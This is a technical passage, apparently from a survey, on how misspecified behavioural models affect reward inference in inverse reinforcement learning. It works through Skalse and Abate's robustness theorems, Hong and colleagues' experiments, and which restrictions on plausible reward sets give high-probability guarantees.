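
### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

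The experiments matter more than the corollaries because they show how large the errors are for biases that people plausibly have. The first experiments use three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. The agent tries to reach a goal worth 3 while avoiding lava, which traps it with a reward of 0, but it can also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moves in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which it infers from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

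Hong and colleagues gave the demonstrator one of two biases and gradually increased it. One bias made the demonstrator underestimate the chance of slipping, so it headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. The other made it discount future rewards too steeply, so it preferred the waypoint. In all three gridworlds, small divergences led to small reward errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same amount of bias caused larger reward errors in one gridworld than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there, so the change in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

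The next experiments use Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter is the pad's horizontal position, and the learner tries 32 values, using 10,000 observations at a time. One simulated demonstrator misjudges how strongly the spacecraft's engines push it sideways. Hong and colleagues stopped another demonstrator's training early to simulate a player who is still learning the game. The relation between divergence and reward error was the same as in the gridworlds.

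Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and a policy was trained to imitate their recorded play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The learner's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large mistake. The result was similar when the model stayed near-optimal and the demonstrator gradually became more human.

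These results are good evidence that some natural biases do little harm when they are small. But every experiment infers a single number, so the set of possible rewards is tiny. In the gridworlds, every reward the learner can infer makes lava bad and the goal worth at least as much as the waypoint. None of these rewards has large shaping terms or ranks all policies backwards, and the estimate can never be more than 2 from the true value. The human experiment also improves the model in an idealised way, by mixing in more of the right answer. A researcher who corrects one bias at a time may not improve the model as steadily.

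### How far the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work. The first is that Euclidean distance does not reflect how rewards rank policies. Suppose the only unknown in the traveller's problem is the reward for the direct route, and the detour is worth 5.6. If the direct route is actually worth 5.5 and the learner infers 5.7, the error is only 0.2, but the learner picks the wrong route and the STARC distance is 1.

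Euclidean distance is still informative, because if no entry of the learned reward is off by more than e, optimising that reward loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in true return. The traveller who takes the wrong route loses only 0.1, but this is the most that the choice of route could lose, which is why the STARC distance is so large. Whether the error is serious depends on whether we care about the absolute loss or the loss as a fraction of the largest possible loss. The absolute loss means little unless we know the scale of the person's reward, and we can infer that scale from behaviour only if we know β.

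The second objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They assume this because they regard ambiguity as a separate issue from misspecification. But the two are connected when the discount is wrong, because the error comes from the ambiguity over shaping. The assumption of a unique best fit excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate's proof depends on.

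They also object, fairly, that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether to expect it in typical cases. Hong and colleagues call the condition natural and say that many natural biases satisfy it, but their experiments test the predicted relation between the two errors, not the condition itself. Read strictly, the condition fails even in their gridworlds, because an agent stuck in lava behaves the same whatever the goal is worth, which makes the curve there flat. The short proof above still holds, because it requires the curve to bend only on average over the states the demonstrator visits.

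The theorems do not conflict. If the learner's model is strongly log-concave with constant c, the divergence between its policies for any θ and θ' is at least (c/2)‖θ − θ'‖², so rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. This is essentially the condition that Skalse and Abate found necessary and sufficient for robustness to small perturbations, with a different measure of distance. They proved that it fails on the full set of rewards, where c is 0 because shaping changes the parameters without changing the behaviour. Hong and colleagues showed what follows when the condition holds.

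Hong and colleagues note a similar pair of results in Bayesian statistics. Houman Owhadi and colleagues showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Björn Sprungk showed that inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

A more recent result, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also depends on its starting assumption that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual sampling error. The assumption resembles Skalse and Abate's description of what a model tolerates, which is a demonstrator who acts on a slightly different reward.

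The remaining disagreement is about which rewards the learner has to consider. Skalse and Abate accept that a restricted set might avoid their negative results on discounts and transition functions, but point out that the set must contain the true reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments always meet this condition because the experimenters chose both the set and the true reward.

### Ordinary mistakes that do harm

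Some failures occur without an adversarial demonstrator or a strange reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated demonstrator was biased with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Across random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a distant one. The learner assumes that it saw both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. This result is compatible with the more optimistic study by Hong and colleagues, which Dragan also co-wrote. A demonstrator who cannot see a reward differs greatly from the model, and the bound in that study allows large errors when the divergence is large.

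A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that assumes the shopper could assess both will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice as evidence for the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who has to guess may be able to err in the safer direction.

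Limited attention causes similar problems, as in the simulated driving task described earlier. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* says such cases are not hard to find. But the driving task tested how well the learner could fit behaviour, not how well it could infer a reward.

When demonstrators are still learning, the result depends on how they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee that its estimate of the full reward improves over time. A viewer who settles on thrillers may never show how they rank the other genres.

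Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a viewer whose estimates converge to the true rewards and who keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule. Such a viewer still sometimes picks less-liked genres, so an observer can infer how much they like each genre from how often they pick it. The observer must also know β and the sum of the rewards. The half-trained player in Lunar Lander was an easier case than either viewer because the only unknown was its landing target.

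The most direct recent evidence about real people comes from Kim and colleagues, whose model of limited planning predicted pedestrians' and drivers' actions better than the standard model did. The rewards inferred by the two models had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the driving task. Training the same model twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, respectively, so changing the model altered the reward little more than retraining did. This suggests that a sizeable error in the planning model need not make the inferred reward much worse.

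The agreement is not close enough to settle the question. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, which would be a STARC distance of 0.35 between standardised rewards. Kim and colleagues compared raw rewards without removing shaping, so the actual distance could be smaller or larger. There is also no true reward to check against, and the two models share many assumptions, including exponential discounting with the same factor. The inferred rewards could therefore be similar and still misrepresent what the participants wanted.

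## The view that a set of likely rewards gives a high-probability guarantee

The theorems about failure cover every possible reward, while the experiments that found little harm covered small sets of fairly ordinary ones. On an intermediate view, only failures within a set of ordinary rewards matter if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the learner chooses its answer from it. A model that is robust within the set will then usually give a good answer, even if it fails badly elsewhere.

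This short argument turns a statement about every reward in a set into a statement about how often the inference succeeds. Skalse and Abate first made it in 2023 for learned rewards that match the true one exactly, and a year later they extended it to rewards that are close to the true one. They offered it as a supplement to their worst-case theorems. In 2023 they called their comments on known priors "fairly preliminary", and in the later work they left more specific results to future research.

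### From robustness to probability

Suppose the true reward R* comes from a prior distribution over rewards and the learner, as before, returns a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The argument as Skalse and Abate gave it in 2024 has three assumptions:

- **Likely truth.** R* lies in the plausible set R̂ with probability 1 − δ.
- **Suitable learner.** If any reward in R̂ fits the observed policy under f, the learner returns a reward from R̂ that fits.
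- **Robust model.** f is ε-robust to misspecification with g on R̂.

The conclusion is that R_h lies within ε of R* with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes four steps.

1. By the first assumption, R* is in R̂ with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that it is.
2. Robustness requires that f can produce, from some plausible reward, any policy that g produces from a plausible reward. At least one reward in R̂ therefore fits the observed policy.
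3. By the second assumption, the learner returns a reward R_h that is in R̂ and satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*).
4. R_h and R* are now both in R̂, and f(R_h) = g(R*). Robustness says that any two such rewards are at most ε apart.

The learner therefore succeeds whenever the true reward is plausible. It may also succeed when the true reward is not plausible, so its probability of success is at least 1 − δ.

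The proof depends on the prior only through the number δ. How the prior spreads probability within the set doesn't affect the guarantee, and the learner doesn't need to know it. If several plausible rewards fit, the learner can even choose among them at random, because step 4 covers them all.

The proof uses only the first and third of the four conditions in the definition of ε-robustness. It doesn't use the second, that the learner would come within ε if its model were correct, or the fourth, that f and g differ. When the model is correct, the second condition can replace the first in the proof, so the guarantee holds in that case too.

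The STARC distance never exceeds 1, so the result also bounds the average distance by (1 − δ)ε + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.109.

The plausible set can come from expert knowledge or from other data. For instance, we might know that the reward cannot depend on certain features of the environment, or that it depends only on the state at the end of an episode. Skalse and Abate give sparse rewards and low-complexity rewards as examples. If people's rewards are usually simple and the learner tries to find a simple one, the model has to be robust only on the set of simple rewards.

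### One assumption about people and one about the learner

A designer can make the second assumption true by choosing a suitable algorithm, but not the first, which is about the people whose behaviour the learner observes. The argument needs both because, as the earlier failures showed, either the true reward or the learned one can be strange.

The traveller from the earlier sections shows what goes wrong without each. A reward is again a list of three numbers, for the direct route, the first leg of the detour and the second leg. Let R̂ contain every reward for which the second leg is worth between −10 and 10 and the traveller, at their own discount, values one route at over 0.5 more than the other. Changing the discount from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the detour's value by 0.05 times the value of the second leg. Within R̂ that is at most 0.5, too little to reverse the traveller's preference. So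 if we compare rewards at a discount of 0.95, a Boltzmann model with either discount is robust on R̂ to a traveller with the other.

Without the second assumption, the learner could return one of the strange rewards described earlier. If it assumes a discount of 0.90 but watches a traveller whose reward is (4.8, 2, 4) and whose discount is 0.95, it might return (4.6, 38, −36), which favours the wrong route at 0.95.

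Without the first assumption, the true reward could be the strange one, (4.8, 38, −36). If the traveller has that reward and a discount of 0.90, a learner that assumes 0.95 and considers only rewards in R̂ will return an ordinary reward such as (5, 2, 4), and again get the preference at 0.95 backwards.

In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proved that a learner's inductive bias does not change which errors a model tolerates if the learned reward must be exactly equivalent to the true one. The bias can help a little if the learned reward only has to be close. If two rewards that lead to the same behaviour are a distance D apart, the triangle inequality again implies that any answer is at least D/2 from one of them. A learner can halve the worst error by choosing a reward midway between them, but no rule can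 do better. A prior helps by making one of the two rewards unlikely, so that the learner can choose the other with little risk.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy if the learner ranks rewards by the same measure that defines the set. Let R̂ contain every reward below some level of complexity, and let the learner return the simplest reward that fits. If any reward in R̂ fits, the simplest one that fits is also in R̂. The learner can find it without being given the cut-off. The same reasoning applies if R̂ contains every reward whose prior density exceeds some threshold and the learner returns the fitting reward with the highest prior density.

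Other reasonable rules can violate the assumption. For example, a Bayesian learner might update the prior on the behaviour and then draw a reward at random from the posterior distribution, which will sometimes give a reward outside R̂. If the model is correct, the draws follow the same overall distribution as the true rewards, so a draw falls outside R̂ with probability δ, and the total failure probability is at most 2δ. If the model is wrong, draws could fall outside R̂ much more often.

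### Success without robustness

Robustness on the plausible set is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Skalse and Abate give an example with four rewards, where R1 is close to R2 and R3 is close to R4, but the two pairs are far apart.

| True reward | Policy the model predicts | Policy the agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | π1 | π1 |
| R2 | π2 | π1 |
| R3 | π2 | π3 |
| R4 | π3 | π3 |

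A learner that sees π1 returns R1. The true reward is then R1 or R2, so R1 is close to it. A learner that sees π3 returns R4, which is close to the true reward for the same reason. The learner therefore succeeds every time, whatever the prior. But f is not ε-robust to g. It predicts π2 for both R2 and R3, which are far apart, and this violates the second condition in the definition.

The first condition can also fail with little harm if every pair that violates it has an extremely unlikely true reward or a learned reward that the learner would never choose.

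The guarantee requires only that the true rewards on which the learner goes wrong have a low total probability. Checking this directly would require knowing both g and the learner's exact rule for choosing. Robustness on a set is a cruder test that still depends on g, but it covers every learner that stays within the set.

### What a smaller set costs

Shrinking the plausible set removes pairs of rewards that the learner might confuse, but it raises the probability that the true reward is outside the set. The simplest possible decision problem shows how the two effects compare.

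An agent has one state and two actions. Let Δ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the future is the same either way, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes action 1 with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The STARC distance here depends only on which action each reward favours. It is 0 if two rewards favour the same action, 1 if they favour different actions, and 0.5 if only one of them favours an action. The learner therefore has to identify the favoured action to get within any ε below 0.5.

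Suppose Δ follows a standard normal distribution. On the full set of rewards, people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically, because Δ can be arbitrarily close to 0 on either side. We can separate them by excluding nearly indifferent people from the plausible set. This sets a minimum on the stakes, which are |Δ|/√2 in this problem.

If the set keeps only rewards with |Δ| of at least 0.2, everyone in it takes action 1 either at least 55 per cent of the time or at most 45 per cent, so opposite preferences differ by at least about 0.10 in the probability of action 1. But 16 per cent of people have a weaker preference, so δ is 16 per cent. Lowering the minimum |Δ| to 0.02 reduces δ to 1.6 per cent but also reduces the gap to 0.01.

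| Smallest size of Δ in the set | Gap between opposite preferences | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 68.3% |

For small values, the gap is about half the minimum and δ is about 0.8 times the minimum, so δ is about 1.6 times the gap. So tolerating ten times as much model error means accepting a failure probability ten times as high.

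This trade-off depends on how clearly people's behaviour reveals their preferences. If β is 5 instead of 1, a minimum of 0.04 is enough for a gap of 0.10, and δ falls from 16 to 3.2 per cent. A wider spread of preferences in the population would have the same effect.

By Skalse and Abate's theorem on perturbations, the model is robust on the set to any change in behaviour smaller than the gap, provided that some plausible reward still fits the changed behaviour under the model. This condition can fail. Under the model, a person with Δ = 0.2 takes action 1 about 55 per cent of the time. If they take it 51 per cent of the time instead, no reward in the set fits, and step 2 of the proof fails.

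The learner then needs another rule, such as assuming that people prefer the action they take more often. This rule gives the right answer for everyone in the set if behaviour differs from the model by less than half the gap. Covering all small errors, including those the model cannot explain, therefore halves the tolerance from about 0.10 to about 0.05.

The failure probability can be much lower than δ. Suppose everyone takes action 1 four percentage points more often than the model predicts. The same rule then fails only for people who slightly prefer action 2, with Δ between −0.16 and 0. They make up 6.4 per cent of the population, compared with the 16 per cent allowed by the guarantee.

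The people outside the set in this example also have little to lose. Someone with |Δ| below 0.2 loses less than 0.2 per choice if the learner gets their preference backwards, even though the STARC distance is 1. Other plausible sets may leave out people with much more at stake. For example, the traveller with the reward (4.8, 38, −36) is left out because one leg of the journey matters too much to them.

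All of this assumes unlimited data. A limited record of choices adds a second source of failure. Even if the model is correct, a learner needs about 270 choices to have a 95 per cent chance of identifying the preference of someone with |Δ| = 0.2, and about 27,000 for someone with |Δ| = 0.02. Reducing δ from 16 to 1.6 per cent in this way therefore takes a hundred times as much data. The 5 per cent chance of error from limited data adds to δ, so the learner with 270 choices could be wrong about up to 21 per cent of people.

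*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves results that hold with high probability, but that probability concerns the error in estimating one expert's reward from data. More data makes that kind of failure less likely but does not reduce δ, because a person with an implausible reward still has it however long we watch them. If a company used the same method on a million customers, a δ of 1 per cent would mean that about 10,000 had rewards outside the set, and repeating the inference would not bring them under the guarantee.

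### Before and after seeing the behaviour

The guarantee applies before the learner has seen any behaviour, and is an average over the true rewards the prior could produce and the policies they would lead to. Once the learner has seen a particular policy, the chance that its answer is wrong may be much higher or lower than δ.

If δ is 1 per cent, the average of these chances over all cases is at most 1 per cent. This allows a 10 per cent chance of failure in a tenth of the cases, or certain failure in one case out of a hundred, as long as the other cases have no chance of failure. In general, the share of cases in which the chance of failure is t or more can be as high as δ/t.

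Suppose 1 per cent of travellers have the reward (4.8, 38, −36) and a discount of 0.90, while the learner assumes 0.95. With β = 1, these travellers take the detour 69 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 10 per cent of all travellers, including these, take the detour at exactly that rate, and that the learner is correct for everyone else. The learner is then correct for 99 per cent of all travellers, but for only about 90 per cent of those who take the detour 69 per cent of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who has just watched such a traveller.

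Sometimes the behaviour itself shows that the risk is high. In the two-action problem, suppose each person's probability of taking action 1 differs from the model's prediction by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05. A learner that judges people by their more frequent action then gets about 4 per cent of them wrong. It makes all of these mistakes among the roughly 16 per cent of people who take action 1 between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, and it misjudges about a quarter of that group. It could decline to answer in these cases and be right about everyone else. The learner watching the travellers cannot identify the risky cases this way, because the unusual travellers behave exactly like ordinary ones.

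The proof would also give a guarantee for the policy that the learner has seen if its first assumption were instead that the true reward is in R̂ with high probability given that policy. But calculating this probability with Bayes' rule requires knowing how often each reward leads to the observed behaviour, which depends on g, and the learner has only f.

Using f instead can make matters worse. At the learner's discount of 0.95, a traveller with the reward (4.8, 38, −36) should take the detour only 27 per cent of the time. If the learner sees the traveller take it 69 per cent of the time and assumes its model is correct, it will rule out this reward even when the traveller has it. Observing the behaviour then makes the learner more confident in the cases where it is wrong. The original guarantee avoids this calculation because its first assumption uses only the prior probability of the set,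 although that probability has to be right.

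## Which restrictions on the reward remove the failures

The high-probability guarantee requires a plausible set on which the model is robust. In 2023, Skalse and Abate made two remarks about such sets that seem to conflict. They concluded from a theorem they had proved that restricting the reward does not significantly change the problem. They then conceded that their negative results about discounts and transition functions might not hold on a restricted set.

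### Why both remarks are right

The theorem applies when the learned reward must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or must have exactly the same optimal policies. First, if a model f tolerates a demonstrator g on the full set of rewards, it also tolerates g on any smaller set, unless f and g agree on that set, which leaves no error to tolerate. Second, if f tolerates g on a plausible set R̂, then on the full set f tolerates some g' that behaves like g for every reward in R̂.

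To prove the second part, let g' equal g for plausible rewards and f for all others. People with implausible rewards then behave exactly as the learner expects, so the learner makes no mistakes about them. This works only if f gives the right answer on the full set of rewards when f is correct, and the theorem excludes models that do not.

If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β on the full set of rewards. On any plausible set, it is therefore robust to a demonstrator only if, for each plausible reward, they act like a Boltzmann-rational agent with some β. Skalse and Abate apply this test to a wrong transition function in their long paper and describe the overall picture as mostly unchanged.

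A wrong discount can pass the same test once the set excludes rewards that favour opposite routes at the true and assumed discounts. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.90 and watches a traveller with the reward (4.8, 2, 4), a discount of 0.95 and β = 1. For this traveller the detour is better by 1. At 0.90 the same reward makes it better by only 0.8, so the traveller acts like someone with a discount of 0.90 and a β of 1.25, and the model tolerates that error in β. A traveller with the reward (4.8, 38, −36) favours opposite routes at the two discounts, and no positive β can account for that. The theorem therefore holds despite the wrong discount if the set contains only travellers of the first kind.

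The test is harder to pass when the agent makes many decisions, because the same β has to work in every state for a given reward. A wrong discount affects choices with delayed consequences more than choices with immediate ones, so a single change in β rarely has the same effect. Exact agreement is therefore hard to achieve on almost any set of rewards.

The exception in the theorem is a second reason the negative results may not hold on a smaller set of rewards. If we compare rewards at a discount other than the learner's, even a correct Boltzmann model cannot determine the optimal policies on the full set, because shaping at the learner's discount can change them. A smaller set may contain no two rewards whose optimal policies differ because of such shaping. If the set contains only one reward, the learner cannot infer the wrong one.

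The long paper extends both parts to rewards that only have to be close, where robustness within ε on R̂ becomes robustness within 2ε on the full set. The proof requires any two rewards for which f gives the same output to be within ε of each other, although the theorem assumes only 2ε. The Boltzmann model meets the stronger requirement if we compare rewards using the learner's own parameters, since rewards that give the same output are then at distance 0.

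A restriction can remove robustness as well as create it, unless the smaller set can still explain every policy that the demonstrator might follow. For example, suppose every plausible reward has stakes of exactly 1, and the learner assumes β = 1 when the demonstrator has β = 2. With the full set of rewards, the learner returns a reward twice as large as the true one and ranks all policies correctly. The plausible set doesn't contain that doubled reward, so no reward in it fits the behaviour.

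### How the candidate sets compare

Several natural restrictions leave at least one of the three failures in place.

| Plausible set | Small changes in behaviour | Slightly wrong discount | Slightly wrong transition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards of one norm | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rewards on state and action only | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| Rewards linear in a few features | Fails without a minimum size | Depends on the features | Depends on the features |
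| One rewarded transition | Fails without a minimum size | Robust if moves are certain | Mostly robust |
| Sparse rewards | Fails without a minimum size | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment |
| Low-complexity rewards | Robust only to minute changes | Can fail | Can fail |

Fixing the norm of the reward does not prevent the failure under small changes in behaviour, as explained earlier, or the failures for a wrong discount and a wrong transition function. The proofs of the last two use a reward that consists only of shaping or S'-redistribution, and we can rescale such a reward to any norm.

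If the norm is limited, however, a tiny error in the discount can reverse the preferences only of travellers who hardly care which route they take. For example, a reward that consists only of shaping at 0.90 and has a norm of 10 is about (0, 6.7, −7.4), or the same with the signs reversed. For a traveller with this reward, the two routes differ in value by 0.37 at a discount of 0.95 and by only 0.007 at 0.901.

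**Rewards on state and action.** Many algorithms use rewards that ignore the outcome of an action. S'-redistribution alone cannot change such a reward, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a model may then tolerate some errors in the transition function. But they also note that shaping and S'-redistribution together can still turn R(s, a) into

R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(S')] − Φ(s),

for any function Φ, where S' is the next state. The new terms depend on both the discount and the transition function.

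Restricting rewards to depend only on state and action leaves the failure under a wrong discount unchanged. The traveller's moves are deterministic, so all the rewards in that example already meet this restriction.

The failure for a wrong transition function usually remains too. For example, the learner might believe that an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability when the real chances are 51 and 49 per cent. Adding 100 to the reward for every action at X and subtracting 100 from the reward for every action at Y does not affect the choice between actions at either state. With γ = 0.9, the learner calculates the same value for the original action as before, but its real value rises by 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8. The reward for the outcome has moved one step later. Only a model that responds to shaping could avoid this problem, and none of the three standard models responds to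 shaping.

**Linear features.** Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a journey's duration and price. If the set of plausible rewards contains R, it then also contains 0.001R and −0.001R, so the failure under small changes in behaviour remains unless the weights have a minimum size.

The features determine whether a wrong discount does harm. Suppose a traveller can reach s2 directly or by a detour through s1, and gets w1 for stopping at s1 and w2 for arriving at s2. The detour is then better by w1 − (1 − γ)w2. If w1 is 7.5 and w2 is 100, the direct route is better by 2.5 at a discount of 0.90, and the detour is better by 2.5 at 0.95. If stopping at s1 is the only feature, the detour is better by w1 at every discount.

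In general, the failures arise when some combination of features is trivial, or nearly trivial, for one of the discounts or transition functions involved. The part of a reward that affects the ranking of policies has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A set of up to that many features can avoid trivial combinations, and a randomly chosen set almost always does. The limit is 96 features for a grid of 32 cells with four moves, and one for the traveller, who has only one real decision.

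**One rewarded transition.** If only a single transition can carry a reward, no two plausible rewards differ by shaping, and the proof about discounts no longer applies. Skalse and Abate point out that this is because the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. An agent with one source of reward should reach it as quickly as possible, and an agent with one source of loss should avoid it or put it off. The optimality model then predicts the same behaviour at every discount, so assuming the wrong discount causes no error.

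This explanation requires actions to have deterministic outcomes. Suppose an agent can take two routes to a prize. A shortcut reaches it with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe road always reaches it but takes two steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.95, the delay multiplies the prize's value by about 0.90, so the safe road is better. With a discount factor of 0.85, the delay multiplies it by about 0.72, so the shortcut is better.

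A learner that assumes a discount of 0.85 and sees an optimal agent take the safe road cannot explain this choice by a reward for the prize, but it can explain it by a penalty for ending up in the dead end. At 0.85, the true reward favours the shortcut and the learned reward favours the safe road, so the STARC distance between them is 1. A smaller error in the discount causes harm in fewer environments. With discounts of 0.90 and 0.901, for example, it causes harm only if the shortcut's chance of success is between 0.810 and 0.812.

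A slightly wrong transition function is mostly harmless here. Two plausible rewards can still differ by S'-redistribution if they reward different outcomes of the same action, but then both favour that action. Small changes in behaviour remain a problem unless the reward has a minimum size.

**Sparse rewards.** A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Sparsity does not rule out small rewards, so it does not prevent the failure under small changes in behaviour. Whether it prevents the failure for a wrong discount depends on how many entries shaping has to change. For the traveller, shaping at s1 changes only the two legs of the detour. The rewards (0, 36, −40) and (0, −36, 40) each have two non-zero entries, but they are indistinguishable at a discount of 0.90 and opposite at 0.95.

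Sparse rewards are easier to tell apart when states have more connections between them. Two rewards with at most k non-zero entries each differ in at most 2k places. If every non-zero trivial reward has more than 2k non-zero entries, a learner with a correct Boltzmann model can distinguish all rewards this sparse. On the grid described earlier, where an agent leaving one side re-enters on the other, shaping at a single cell changes the reward for the four moves into that cell and the four moves out of it. If moves are deterministic and the grid is at least three cells wide, every non-zero trivial reward on state and action has at least eight non-zero entries. The learner can therefore tell apart any two rewards with at most three non-zero entries each.

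**Low-complexity rewards.** If complexity means the length of the shortest description, only finitely many rewards fall below any given limit, so the non-trivial ones have a minimum size. That minimum may be extremely small, because a number such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a short description. Simplicity also does not exclude the rewards that cause problems when the discount is wrong. The reward (4.8, 38, −36) is hardly more complex than (4.8, 2, 4), and (0, 0.9, −1) is simple even though it consists only of shaping for a discount of 0.90. Skalse and Abate do not prove that any model is robust on either sparse or low-complexity rewards.

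### Recovering rewards with a simple structure

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, show what such assumptions can achieve when the behavioural model is correct. Their agents follow the causal-entropy model for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that may change over time. Even a learner that knows the policy exactly can determine the reward only up to one free number for each state and time step. This ambiguity is the shaping described above for rewards on state and action, except that Φ can also change over time.

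One of Shehab and colleagues' assumptions is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval as far back as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new interval. They proved that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a reward with the fewest possible changes, but the true reward may change more often. Several constant rewards may also explain the behaviour within an interval, and the algorithm picks any one of them.

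The other assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the learner does not know in advance. If the rewards at successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of that matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, which is a standard approximation.

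The first method was tested on a five-by-five grid over 50 steps, with ten random reward functions that each changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given either the exact policy or one estimated from 8 million recorded runs. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000.

Small errors in the estimated policy disrupt the structure that the method looks for. If a reward stays constant for ten steps, random errors make the behaviour at each step look slightly different, and a single constant reward may no longer fit exactly. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept any reward that fits within a margin of error, though a wider margin can hide more real changes in the reward.

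If the runs visit all cells equally, 200,000 runs give 8,000 observations for each cell and time step. For an action with probability 0.2, the margin is then about 0.14 in log probability. Each change in the experiment altered individual rewards by random amounts, with a maximum between 0.1 and 0.4, so a change can easily fall within a margin of 0.14. With 8 million runs, the margin is about 0.02.

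The second method produced rewards that also predicted behaviour well under a different transition function. Shehab and colleagues inferred the reward from the exact policy on the open grid, then used it to predict behaviour on one grid with blocked passages and another with cells that are hard to leave. On the blocked grid, the log-likelihood of the correct behaviour was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward. On the grid with hard-to-leave cells, it was −1.244, compared with −1.222 for the true reward. Two earlier methods scored between −1.278 and −1.355.

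No learner can guarantee this kind of transfer on the full set of rewards, so a good structural assumption can help. But these experiments did not test the effect of a wrong behavioural model. A wrong discount alone could disrupt the structure, because it would generally make a constant reward look to the learner like a changing one.

### A minimum on the stakes and a maximum on the norm

The examples above suggest excluding both near-trivial rewards and extreme ones. Skalse and Abate do not prove that this is enough, but it can be proved from their results. The following argument is not in any of their papers.

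Suppose that R̂ is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Suppose also that every reward in R̂ has norm at most B and stakes at least m, for some m > 0. Then the worst error of the Boltzmann model on R̂ goes to zero as the perturbation size ρ goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then there is some ε such that, however small ρ is, R̂ contains two rewards more than ε apart whose policies are within ρ of each other.
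2. Take a sequence of such pairs with ρ shrinking to zero. Because R̂ is closed and bounded, some of these pairs form a sequence that converges to a pair of rewards in R̂.
3. The Boltzmann model is continuous, so the two limiting rewards have the same policy. They therefore differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and the distance between them is 0.
4. The STARC distance is continuous wherever the stakes are positive. The pairs in the sequence must therefore end up less than ε apart, which contradicts step 1.

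The stakes need a minimum because normalisation divides by them, and a maximum because large rewards can make some actions extremely rare. In the earlier example of swapping two bad actions worth −10 and −1,000, multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the distance between the two rewards but makes their policies even harder to tell apart.

The result also covers small errors in the discount and the transition function. On a bounded set, a small enough change in either has only a small effect on the policy for every reward, so the demonstrator is a ρ-perturbation of the model with a small ρ. Here the maximum has to apply to the whole norm, not just to the stakes. For example, the reward (4.8, 38, −36) has stakes of only 0.48 at a discount of 0.90, but its large trivial part is no longer trivial at 0.95. The same proof works for the causal-entropy model but not for the optimality model,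 which is not continuous.

These results are consistent with the negative theorems. The theorem about small changes in behaviour assumes that the plausible set contains every reward of some norm, including near-trivial ones, which the minimum on the stakes excludes. The theorems about discounts and transition functions cover the full set of rewards, and their proofs use a reward that is trivial under one discount or transition function but not under another. If that reward's norm is at most B, its stakes shrink with the error and eventually fall below m.

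When a traveller's discount is 0.95, restricting the reward to a norm of at most 10 and stakes of at least 0.3 is enough to prevent a learner that assumes a discount of 0.90 from getting the preferred route wrong. The similar set in the previous section gave the same guarantee.

The strict definition of robustness can still fail at the edge of the set, where there may be no plausible reward that fits the observed policy exactly, as in the earlier problem with one state and two actions. The learner can avoid this failure by returning the plausible reward whose predicted policy is closest to the observed one. The true reward's predicted policy is within ρ of the observed policy, and the returned reward's is at least as close. The two predicted policies are therefore within 2ρ of each other, so the argument above applies with 2ρ in place of ρ.

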